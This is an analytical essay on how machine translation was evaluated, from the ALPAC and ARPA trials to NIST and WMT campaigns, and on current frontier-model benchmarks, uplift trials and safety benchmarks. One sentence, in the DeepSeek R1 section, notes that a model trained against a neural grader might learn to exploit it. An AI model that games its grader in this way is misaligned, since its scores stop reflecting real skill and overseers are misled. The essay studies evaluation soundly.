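The National Academy of Sciences committee ran a small trial of this kind in the 1960s. It sent 23 translators two excerpts from *Machine and Thought*, the book Carroll used in his experiment. They translated the first excerpt (1,135 words) in the ordinary way and received a machine translation of the second (765 words) to correct. They timed themselves and filled in a questionnaire. Eleven of them held JPRS contracts, six were full-time government translators, three worked for commercial agencies and three taught Russian.

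The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both translation and post-editing. Twelve people were faster at post-editing and 11 were slower. The four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5, a gain of 60%. The committee reported this gain as 37%, apparently because it divided by their new speed instead of their old one.

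Some of this pattern would have appeared even if the machine's output made no difference, because people who happen to be quick on one passage tend to be nearer the average on the next. But that effect alone would have left post-editing speeds as spread out as translation speeds. Post-editing speeds ranged only from 3.9 to 12.7 words a minute, compared with 4.2 to 19.5 for translation, so the output seems to have sped up the slower translators and slowed down the faster ones.

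The equal averages are weaker evidence. Everyone translated the same excerpt and post-edited the same second excerpt, so if the second was easier, post-editing would have looked faster than it was. The West German glossary trial avoided this problem by having its translators swap methods on a second text. ALPAC's trial also measured only speed and ease, and translators can post-edit faster if they leave mistakes in.

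Eight of the translators found post-editing harder than translation, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one was undecided between easier and about the same. Eight said they almost had to translate the original to correct the machine's version. Many complained about contorted syntax and the number of alternative words. Several found the output helpful for technical terms. One suggested giving translators just a vocabulary list and letting them translate directly, which is close to what the West Germans were doing.

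Eleven translators were willing to post-edit regularly at a lower rate than they earned for translation, and six of them would have accepted half that rate or less. At the speeds they had just recorded, ten of the eleven would have earned less per hour. They may have preferred the work or overestimated how much time it saved them. Either way, their willingness was a poor measure of the work's value to an employer.

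### ARPA's tests of people with machines

ARPA originally planned to measure both the quality of a translation and the human time it took. *Machine Translation Evaluation Methodology* (Baker, Brown and colleagues, 1992) proposed charts with time on one axis and quality or comprehension on the other. Developers could enter a system as a stand-alone translator, as an aid to a person, or as both. An aid that halved the time without lowering quality would be easy to spot on such a chart.

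The people using the systems were to be "Level II" translators, who knew both languages but were not professionals. Each would first translate sample passages, so that the evaluators could adjust for speed:

adjusted time = time taken × (average time of all translators on the samples / this translator's time on the samples)

If a translator averaged 80 minutes on the samples and the group averaged 60, an hour of his work in the test would count as 45 minutes.

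*The DARPA Methodology* (White, 1992) describes the first full test. Each research team received 18 newspaper passages, and its translators translated half with the system and half without. Unedited machine output counted as taking no human time. Candide with human help gave the best combination of time and quality. Lingstat with human help did well on time but less well on comprehension.

ARPA dropped the human-assisted tests after January 1994. White and colleagues explain that the "novice" translators varied too much in skill. The machine appeared to save less time when the translator was better than a novice, and more when the translator was good with the software. The evaluators also could not separate the effect of the translation engine from that of the editing tools around it, and in some systems it wasn't clear which was which. They decided to test only the "core technology", the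 engine that turns a string of words in one language into a string in another.

The complaint about skill is convincing when each system has so few users. In January 1994, Candide and Lingstat had two translators each, and Pangloss had four. Adjusting for speed does not solve this, because it assumes that a machine saves everyone the same proportion of their time. In ALPAC's trial, post-editing doubled one translator's speed and cut another's by more than half. With two translators per system, differences between the translators could easily have explained a difference between systems. Using more translators would have fixed this, but it would also have cost more.

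Testing more translators would not have separated the engine's effect from that of the tools, but only some sponsors need to separate the two. An office buying a system pays for both and wants to know how well they work together. ARPA needed the separation because it was funding research on engines, and a good editing screen could have hidden a bad engine.

The change let ARPA compare research and commercial systems on the same footing. But the tests no longer produced evidence about whether a system helped anyone, even though White and colleagues thought that no system then in development was likely to be used without substantial human help. The change put Pangloss at the greatest disadvantage, since its designers had expected a user to resolve ambiguities during translation. Its last place among the Spanish systems in January 1994 fairly reflected its unaided output but may have underrated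 the product they had in mind. NIST made the same distinction in 2005, when it set Linear B's human-assisted score apart from the rest.

### Matching output to a task

Eduard Hovy, who co-wrote the 1992 plan, had already suggested another approach with Kenneth Church in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (1991). They argued that developers should look for uses that suit imperfect output. In their view, a good application had to make economic sense, appeal to its intended users and avoid competing with people at tasks people do better.

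In 1992, JEIDA applied similar thinking to buying a system. Its criteria used 14 factors to describe a user's circumstances and another 14 to describe a system, so that a buyer could compare the two and see which product fitted. This takes account of needs that a single ranking ignores, but it only predicts usefulness. A buyer would still have to time some translators to check the prediction.

White and Taylor (1998), in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, proposed a scale of six tasks that intelligence analysts and other readers do with translations, ordered by how well each task tolerates translation errors. They expected the most tolerant task to be discarding irrelevant documents, followed by finding relevant ones, ranking them by importance, extracting specified facts, writing a summary and, last, publishing. A system good enough for one task should then be good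 enough for all the more tolerant ones.

One of their examples shows why the task matters. In a professional translation, a class had about 30 students, 70% of them Japanese. The machine translation ended "the inside seven tenths was the Japanese person". Someone sorting documents could tell that the text had something to do with Japanese people, but someone collecting enrolment figures could not safely use it.

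Under the project's plan, analysts would sort translations from ARPA's tests by whether they could work with them, then carry out a set task. The task would check their judgments, because people tend to say they can work with a document even when they can't. The project would then use the errors that made a translation unusable for each task to build a short file of test sentences for new systems.

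The order of the tasks was only a hypothesis. A summary might still be useful with a wrong date that would ruin an extraction, even though they ranked summaries as the more demanding task. They accepted that the order might vary with the subject. If it varies much, a system's place on the scale is a poor guide to whether it is good enough for a particular job.

### A language test for machines

In 2003 Ray Clifford, chancellor of the US Defense Language Institute, suggested measuring translation systems with the kind of test the military gives its linguists, the Defense Language Proficiency Test. Jones, Shen and Herzog (2009), in *Machine Translation for Government Applications*, describe the version their group built with the institute. People read a text translated into English, either carefully by a human or by a machine, and answer questions about its most important content. The questions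 follow the Interagency Language Roundtable scale, on which level 1 covers simple announcements, level 2 factual reports and instructions, and level 3 editorials and arguments. The pass mark is 70%.

The table gives the share of questions that readers answered correctly. In 2006 the systems also had to recognise recorded Arabic speech before translating it.

| Level | 2004, human translation | 2004, machine | 2006, human translation | 2006, machine |
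|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 97% | 77% |
| 2 | 91% | 76% | 96% | 82% |
| 3 | 79% | 51% | 88% | 51% |

These figures are much easier to use than a BLEU score. An officer could use them to decide that staff may read machine-translated factual reports but not editorials. The comparison with human translations is necessary because level 3 texts were hard for readers even in good English. In 2004, readers of machine-translated level 3 texts scored 49 points below 100%, but only 28 of those points were due to the machine translation. The tests in the two years used different texts, so the table can't show how fast the systems improved.

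In a 2008 test of ten Arabic and ten Chinese systems, readers of the best Arabic system's output did almost as well as readers of the human translation. The Chinese systems were far behind.

Jones and colleagues also compared the answers with HTER, the measure DARPA used for its targets in GALE. Comprehension fell by about 12 points for every 10-point rise in HTER, but HTER explained only a third of the variation between questions. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because a translation error affects a question only if it occurs in the part of the text that contains the answer. Comprehension and HTER would probably agree more closely if each were averaged over a whole system.

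One question was what a text said about warnings before the 2000 attack on the warship USS *Cole*. The human translation said that the ship "did not receive any telephone threats", but the machine translation said it was "to receive a telephone threats". Everyone who read the human translation answered correctly, and everyone who read the machine translation answered incorrectly. HTER would have counted the missing negative as only a few edits.

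In 2007 the same group tested a narrower task for the US Army. Soldiers read a translated interview and filled in a screening form with the person's name, address, languages and other details. With speech translation they got about 30% right, well below the pass mark. In one interview the machine turned the name Abdul into "milk a mechanic". When the researchers gave the translation program an accurate transcript of the Arabic, scores improved, and in some cases the output was usable. The translation engine was the same both times, so the speech recogniser was the bigger problem. The researchers would have missed this if they had tested only the "core technology", and they could not have located the fault by testing only the complete device.

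### One model, two scores

People who test frontier models make a decision like ARPA's when they choose a harness, meaning the software, tools and instructions through which they run a model. The choice has recently made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things.

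The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the best official scores as 0.51% at the launch in March and 7.78% by GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

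OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that July's score understated its model's ability. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from earlier turns. The other turned on compaction, which condenses a long session so the model can continue it. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

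*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports results for OpenAI's next major model with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives some of the scores and running costs. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

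| GPT-6 Astra's effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement, according to EconoTimes (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% result in *ARC Prize 2026*.

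The 70.3% measures how efficiently the model plays when it has to rely on its own notes, and the 100% measures its efficiency when it also keeps its earlier reasoning. The 100% seems fairer for comparison with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. It is also the better guide for customers, at least if GPT-6.2 Astra resembles its predecessor, which cost less to run with the adapter at every effort level in the table.

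The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, so it beat GPT-6.2 Astra under those conditions. But the same conditions don't affect every model equally. A model that depends heavily on its preserved reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning, much as Pangloss lost more than Candide when ARPA removed the user.

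Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with Schema. When a game scored below 80, Schema reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. More importantly, Schema's designers had worked out a good way to approach such games and built it in, so they deserve part of the credit for the intelligence the system showed. This kind of help is much less general than keeping a model's own reasoning.

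This line between model and harness can also move. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra without Schema, it saw the model reduce the games to logical rules and invent a shorthand for planning its moves. By September, a new model was largely doing for itself what outside engineers had supplied in July.

For a safety evaluation, the relevant system is the most capable one somebody might plausibly build from the model. An evaluator who took July's 7.78% as the limit of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would have been badly wrong within weeks, even though the model had not changed.

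### Timing people with AI and without it

ARPA's tests with novice translators were in effect an early attempt to measure uplift, the gain from working with the machine. METR ran an uplift trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had them list real tasks in large software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. A random draw then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

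change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of nearly 40%. AI actually increased the programmers' time by 19%, but they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

This trial avoided several of ARPA's problems. Each programmer worked under both conditions, there were far more tasks, and nobody tried to separate the model's effect from the editor's. The programmers also defined the tasks before these were randomly assigned to a condition, so longer code did not count as a gain, as it can in studies that count lines of code. The slowdown was measured among people who knew their projects very well and used tools from early 2025, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate for programmers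 in general, let alone for current models. The error in the programmers' own estimates may be the more lasting result, because much of the evidence about AI's usefulness comes from asking users.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its results were unreliable. The table compares this trial with the first one and a pilot from November 2026.

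| Trial | Comparison | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | AI allowed or not | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 programmers from the first trial | AI allowed or not | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | AI allowed or not | −4% | −15% to +9% |
| November 2026 pilot | Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | About −45% | |

By late 2025 many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's trial, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR (2026) thinks the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI would have sped up most, so the true speed-up was likely larger than the trial found.

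A reanalysis partly supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, so losing such tasks would lower the average. But 12% is modest, and the data don't cover the tasks that programmers never submitted.

METR's pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone gets AI, nobody has a reason to refuse a trial like this, and METR can repeat it with each new model. But it covers only one task, and because it compares two models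 with each other, it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with having no AI.

For dangerous abilities, the useful comparison is with what people can already do using the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. So few people completed the whole set that the groups differed by about one person. The trial is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it is too weak to rule out a moderate one.

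### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Trials with people are slow, and some benchmarks now try to apply users' standards without running such trials. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. This is stricter than checking that the program runs, because a maintainer can also reject code that is hard to read or doesn't suit the project. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in Anthropic's comparison.

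Suppose this means that a maintainer would merge 49.1% of the model's changes as they stand. Somebody still has to read all of them to find out which. If the rejected ones are worthless and a person must then do those tasks from scratch, the model saves time only when

review time < 0.491 × time to do the task by hand

For a two-hour task, the limit on review time is 59 minutes. A maintainer who can judge a change in ten minutes saves a lot of time, while one who needs an hour would do slightly better to write the code himself. The rule is too harsh if a rejected change needs only a small correction, and ALPAC's translators faced the same uncertainty about post-editing.

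## How evaluation campaigns steered research

A company that wants a high score on FrontierCode has a reason to train its models to write code that maintainers like. In the 1980s, sponsors of language research noticed this effect of testing and used it deliberately. Their choice of test influenced the work of many researchers, including some they never paid.

### The common-task method

Into the 1980s, DARPA gave large AI grants to a few eminent researchers and had little idea what it was getting for the money. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based largely on interviews and archives, reports that some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged a talk partly by how nervous the speaker seemed. Speech recognition, meanwhile, had lost nearly all its funding. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, had compared the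 field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline".

In 1985 Allen Sears of DARPA proposed a competition that would let the agency measure its return, and in 1987 his colleague Charles Wayne ran the first one. (Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, gives Wayne the credit for the idea.) The method became known as the common task framework. It has five steps:

1. The sponsor chooses a task and a measure of success, such as the share of words that a program transcribes correctly.
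2. It gives every team the same training data.
3. The teams run their systems on new data, and a neutral body scores the output.
4. The teams meet at a workshop and explain their methods to each other.
5. The sponsor considers the scores when it awards money, while teams without funding compete for standing.

Losing teams learn from the winner at the workshop. NIST required participants in its translation tests to attend, and it marked two Chinese institutes in its official 2005 results for failing to do so.

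Wayne's first contest had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's speech recogniser followed rules, while BBN's used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how probable different sounds and words are. BBN's was slightly more accurate. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical method won clearly. The method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system and later led the company's team in GALE. The contest gave sceptics a result they could not easily explain away.

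The method also required data that researchers could share. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because a lack of such data was holding research back. The consortium later supplied the training text for NIST's translation tests, so a team anywhere could train on the same text as a DARPA contractor.

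### From speech to translation

IBM's Candide brought statistical methods from speech recognition to translation. ARPA's tests in the early 1990s were the first campaign to include both statistical and rule-based systems. Doddington calls evaluation a "forcing function" for language research, but in translation the cost of human judges kept this effect weak until BLEU was introduced.

By then Wayne was managing TIDES, the DARPA programme for finding and translating foreign news. In his 2002 speech *Human Language Technology*, he said that DARPA could not pay outside groups to take part in its tests but did cover the cost of running them. DARPA therefore paid for the data and the scoring, and got the work of teams whose salaries others paid. Twenty teams from seven countries took part in the 2005 test, including universities, companies and a US Army laboratory.

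WMT grew out of a shared task at a 2005 workshop on parallel texts, which are documents paired with their translations. Its organisers chose European languages and mostly used the proceedings of the European Parliament. EU research projects such as EuroMatrix paid part of the cost. WMT had no contracts to award, so teams entered for reputation, and in the early years they supplied many of the judges. *DIL Lecture 11* (Koehn, 2006) summed up the state of the field as "Progress driven by MT Competitions".

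### Arabic, Chinese and the news

Wayne's reasons for working on English, Chinese and Arabic were that the languages were important and differed greatly from each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA accelerated its work on Arabic. Researchers around the world followed the choice of languages, although neither of Wayne's reasons concerned which languages most people needed translated. Google's statistical translation service also started with Arabic and English, according to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023).

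*Overview of Statistical MT* (2006), a conference tutorial, says that most research on statistical translation had concentrated on a few languages with plenty of data. It estimates that about 200 million words of text with English translations were available for Chinese, Arabic and French, but only about 30 million for other Western European languages. DARPA contributed to this gap, but so did the United Nations, which publishes documents in Arabic, Chinese and French. Those documents would have made the three languages easier to work on even without any contest. It is therefore hard to tell how far DARPA steered researchers towards Arabic and how far it chose a language for which they could already get text.

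The focus on news is easier to attribute to the sponsor. TIDES was meant to help analysts follow foreign reports, and news agencies produce clean, well-edited text every day. In 2005 the whole test was 100 articles in each language from Agence France-Presse and Xinhua, China's state news agency. NIST warned that the results did not indicate how well the systems would perform in applications. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, noticed that systems generally did much better in academic contests than on the tasks his sponsors cared about. Church and others have called this difference "Godfrey's gap".

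### Google's win in 2005

In 2004 Google took an interest in Franz Och's entry in a DARPA contest, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), and Och joined the company that year. In 2005 Google entered NIST's test for the first time and came first in every track it entered. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Task and permitted data | Google | Next best automatic system |
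|---|---|---|
| Arabic, the consortium's data only | 0.513 | University of Southern California, 0.466 |
| Arabic, any public data | 0.514 | Sakhr, 0.340 |
| Chinese, the consortium's data only | 0.353 | University of Southern California, 0.307 |
| Chinese, any public data | 0.352 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 0.129 |

Och (2005) told Google's readers in *The machines do the translating* that the system had learned from sets of documents and their translations. It also used a very large language model, which then meant a table of English word sequences and their probabilities. This model required only English text, so a company with a copy of the web could make it enormous.

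Saphra and colleagues describe a talk that Och gave in 2005 at the workshop where WMT's predecessor took place. His main slide showed accuracy rising each time Google doubled the English text. In symbols,

BLEU ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(number of words)

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. If *b* is half a point, going from one billion words to a trillion takes about ten doublings and adds five points. One of the paper's authors was in the audience and recalls that people were visibly shaken, because years of their research suddenly seemed not to matter. Google soon had a model trained on two trillion words.

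The official scores do not quite fit this story. When Google could use any public data, its Arabic score rose by less than a tenth of a point and its Chinese score fell slightly. When both teams could use only the consortium's data, Google beat the University of Southern California by nearly five points in both languages. Google must therefore have won mainly through better methods, engineering or enough computers to make full use of data that its rivals also had. The consortium's collection included years of English news from the same agencies as the test articles, which may explain why other text added so little. In 2008, when the test also covered text from the web, extra data added about two points to Google's Arabic score.

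The result still changed what people worked on. Och (2006) wrote in *Statistical machine translation live* that most of the best commercial systems were still rule-based and needed a lot of work by linguists. Statistical systems came first in NIST's tests year after year, helped a little by BLEU's bias in their favour, and within a few years a company starting a translation service had little reason to write rules. Other teams also pursued scale. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models*, by a GALE team, reported a gain of up to 1.6 BLEU points from combining models of sentence structure with word sequences from up to a trillion words of web pages.

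Scale gave large companies an advantage in translation into English for about eight years. They dominated until 2013, when an academic group won convincingly on modest hardware with KenLM, a program that stored language models very efficiently.

### What the tests left out

Researchers paid little attention to whole documents because human judges and BLEU both compared translations one sentence at a time. A team therefore gained almost nothing by making an article consistent.

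Evaluation campaigns were slow to focus on informal language. NIST's last test, held in 2015, 14 years after its first, used online chat, text messages and telephone conversations. It was also the first to let teams translate directly from audio (NIST, 2015). WMT's main task focused on news until 2022.

Rare languages received the least attention. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers had to collect Haitian Creole text in a hurry to build a translation system for relief workers. Two later American programmes were meant to correct this neglect. In one of them, LORELEI, which DARPA started in 2015, teams prepared general tools and learned which language they had to handle only when NIST announced it at the start of the test. In 2016 it was Uyghur, spoken mainly in western China. Teams had a small amount of text, brief help from a native speaker and a series of deadlines. Besides translating,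 they had to extract facts that a relief worker could use, such as who needed what and where.

MATERIAL began in 2017 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. An analyst typed a query in English, and the system searched text and speech in a language such as Swahili or Somali, then returned English summaries of what it found. Its main score for each query was

1 − *P*(miss) − β × *P*(false alarm)

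where *P*(miss) is the share of relevant documents that the system fails to find, *P*(false alarm) is the share of irrelevant documents that it returns, and β sets the penalty for false alarms. Suppose β is 40 and a collection has 20 relevant documents and 9,980 irrelevant ones. A system that finds 15 of the relevant documents and returns 50 irrelevant ones scores 1 − 0.25 − 0.20, or 0.55. A system that returns nothing scores zero.

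A translation that would earn a poor BLEU score can do well on this measure if it gets the important words right. The measure is much closer to an analyst's job than BLEU is, and resembles the task scale that White and Taylor proposed in 1998. Both programmes kept the common-task method and changed the task, which suggests that their sponsors blamed the neglect on the choice of tests rather than on testing itself. Machine translation was still impossible for the vast majority of the world's 7,000 or so languages in 2023, according to Saphra and colleagues. Surprise tests encourage researchers to build tools that work with little text, but they don't supply more text in these languages.

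### Rescue or monoculture

The first argument for the campaigns is that they helped secure funding. Church writes that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America when Wayne started, because Pierce had accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit. A contest on unseen data made both much harder. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that sponsors kept paying because they could see scores improve from year to year. One of his colleagues initially complained that formal tests were like being back in first grade, but researchers who had objected to a test twice a year were later testing themselves every hour.

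*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and budget with making the method normal in AI and helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test data on the internet and tested against it repeatedly, where statisticians would have locked it away, but the progress was still real.

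Church helped revive statistical methods around 1990 and is now one of the critics. He recalled in 2011 that his group had wanted only to be included, and that their success had left little room for anyone else. In 2017 he complained that the research literature was becoming a giant leaderboard, with better numbers and less insight. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning research should be about ideas, adds that the winning method often depends on which test set the organisers happened to choose.

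Koch and Peterson make the broadest argument, that AI has become a monoculture in which one approach, building ever larger neural networks, has crowded out the others. When researchers need a record score to publish, the safest plan is to improve the current best system slightly. A new approach usually starts out worse, and its inventor can't publish until it catches up. They also say that papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned well from little data looked good even if other methods eventually beat it. Papers now report a table of final scores, which hides that advantage, the one that matters most for a rare language.

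They criticise benchmarks, but they also conclude that AI's greatest progress came after, and "largely because", researchers gave up control of their own agenda. The narrowness they criticise is part of their explanation for the speed of that progress.

Koch and Peterson's statistical evidence for crowding out is weaker than their historical evidence. In 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, they found that work on neural networks grew rapidly from around 2013 while work on other methods stayed roughly level. This could have happened because researchers were being pushed away from promising alternatives, or simply because neural networks were better. The timing also weakens the argument, since competitive benchmarks had existed for 25 years by then and had coexisted with a healthy variety of methods for most of that time. Koch and Peterson recognise this and say that the monoculture also required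 large datasets, fast chips and rich companies.

The campaigns may sometimes have made the field more open to unfashionable methods. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that neural networks were stigmatized and might have taken many more years to gain acceptance without ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A committee of experts would probably have rejected hidden Markov models in 1987 and neural networks in 2011, but both won on tests that their opponents had accepted in advance.

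### Separating the campaigns from data and computers

Scores rose while text became plentiful and computers much faster, so the campaigns may be getting credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Two past cases offer some evidence.

In 2006 researchers built a translation system with a small neural language model. Few others took up the idea, although NIST and WMT held tests nearly every year. Interest grew around 2014, when graphics chips had made large networks practical to train, and within two years neural systems dominated WMT's tasks. Google switched its translation service to a neural system in 2016. The contests apparently did little to encourage work on the method while it was losing, but once it worked, their results quickly convinced the rest of the field.

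ImageNet is similar. The network that won its 2012 contest had nearly the same design as one from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000 and ran on graphics chips. The added computing power helps explain the improvement, and the contest drew wide attention to it. The network also needed ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images, which existed because researchers had built a benchmark. The Linguistic Data Consortium's text came about in a similar way, so counting data as a separate cause would give the campaigns too little credit.

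Nobody has measured well how strongly a contest draws effort towards its own subject, but a sponsor could do so with an experiment. It could pick 20 languages with similar amounts of text, buy the same training data for each, and hold yearly contests in ten of them, chosen at random. After five years, judges who don't know which languages were in the contests would rate the best available translations in all 20. Data and computers would be equal on average between the two groups, so a clear difference in quality would be due to the contests. The experiment would miss the benefit of any method that teams invented for one language and reused in the others, which may be the contests' largest benefit.

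### Benchmarks and what companies train

For frontier models, the connection between a test and training is often more direct than it was in translation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described an example in its January 2025 report on the model R1. In an early experiment, the model attempted mathematics and programming problems, a program checked each answer, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The model's score on an American school mathematics contest with whole-number answers rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network grade the reasoning in this experiment because the model might learn to exploit the grader, a problem researchers had already met when they used neural metrics to choose translations.

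A benchmark that a program can mark also serves as a template for training material. A company that wants a better score can write thousands of similar problems and train its model on them without seeing the test. This is legitimate and produces real skill, as tuning to BLEU often did. But it works only where a program can check for success, and no program can reliably check whether a research article has found the important point.

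This may help explain why Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Epoch's results are consistent with such a gap, since even the models that led its benchmark index fell short when Epoch tested them on its staff's work.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the benchmarks. Companies have reasons to train on code and mathematics besides their prominence in benchmark tables, since both are easy to check and code also sells well. ARC-AGI-3 shows that rapid progress does not require customers. Nobody would pay for a model to play its puzzle games, but the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. Either the publicity led companies to work on such puzzles, or general improvements carried over to them. Testing models on a private set of equally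 checkable puzzles, which no company knew about, could distinguish these explanations. If scores on the private set rose just as fast, the public benchmark would have been recording progress more than directing it.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Steering becomes a problem for safety if companies can improve a "safety" score just by building stronger models. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, a title that refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They first gave each model a single capability score:

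capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

Each *z* is the model's result on one capability benchmark, adjusted so that all the benchmarks have the same average and spread. The weights, *w*, capture as much of the variation among models as possible. The researchers then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this score.

Scores on many safety benchmarks were very closely related to models' general capability. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on others, such as tests of bias and of the tendency to flatter users, were much less related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models were more dangerous.

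Small choices of measure can make a large difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, averages

(*p* − *y*)²

over all the questions, where *p* is the model's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and always says it is 90% sure, while another is right on 60% and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24. A developer could report the difference as better honesty about uncertainty, when the first model just knows more. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

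"Safetywashing" (2024) recommends that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability alone won't solve. This is good advice for a funder with limited money, since companies will pay for capability anyway.

A benchmark's correlation with capability is less useful for deciding whether it measures safety. Some safety does improve with capability, since a model that misunderstands a doctor's question can cause harm. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have no correlation with capability and would be worthless. The correlation also depends on which models are tested. Including both very weak and very strong models tends to raise it, as outliers did for BLEU. A safety test might follow capability across that range and still reveal important differences among the five best models,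 which are the ones a regulator would be comparing. A high correlation also does not mean that the problem will be solved in time. If failures fall from 20% to 2% as models grow stronger, the models rank the same on safety as on capability, but 2% may still be far too many.

### When developers pay for the research

DARPA tested Arabic translation because the government needed it. A company that pays for its own research will mostly choose tasks that customers will pay for or that make its products look good. Koch and Peterson date the shift to company-funded research to the 2010s. They write that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Church, who had directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters". Companies and elite universities now also produce most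 of the widely used benchmarks.

A company's own measure can mislead it too. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) includes the Netflix Prize in its history of benchmarks as competitions. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never put the full winning system into service, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering. Netflix bore the loss from its mistake and could drop the measure once it stopped being useful, but when a measure of safety is wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

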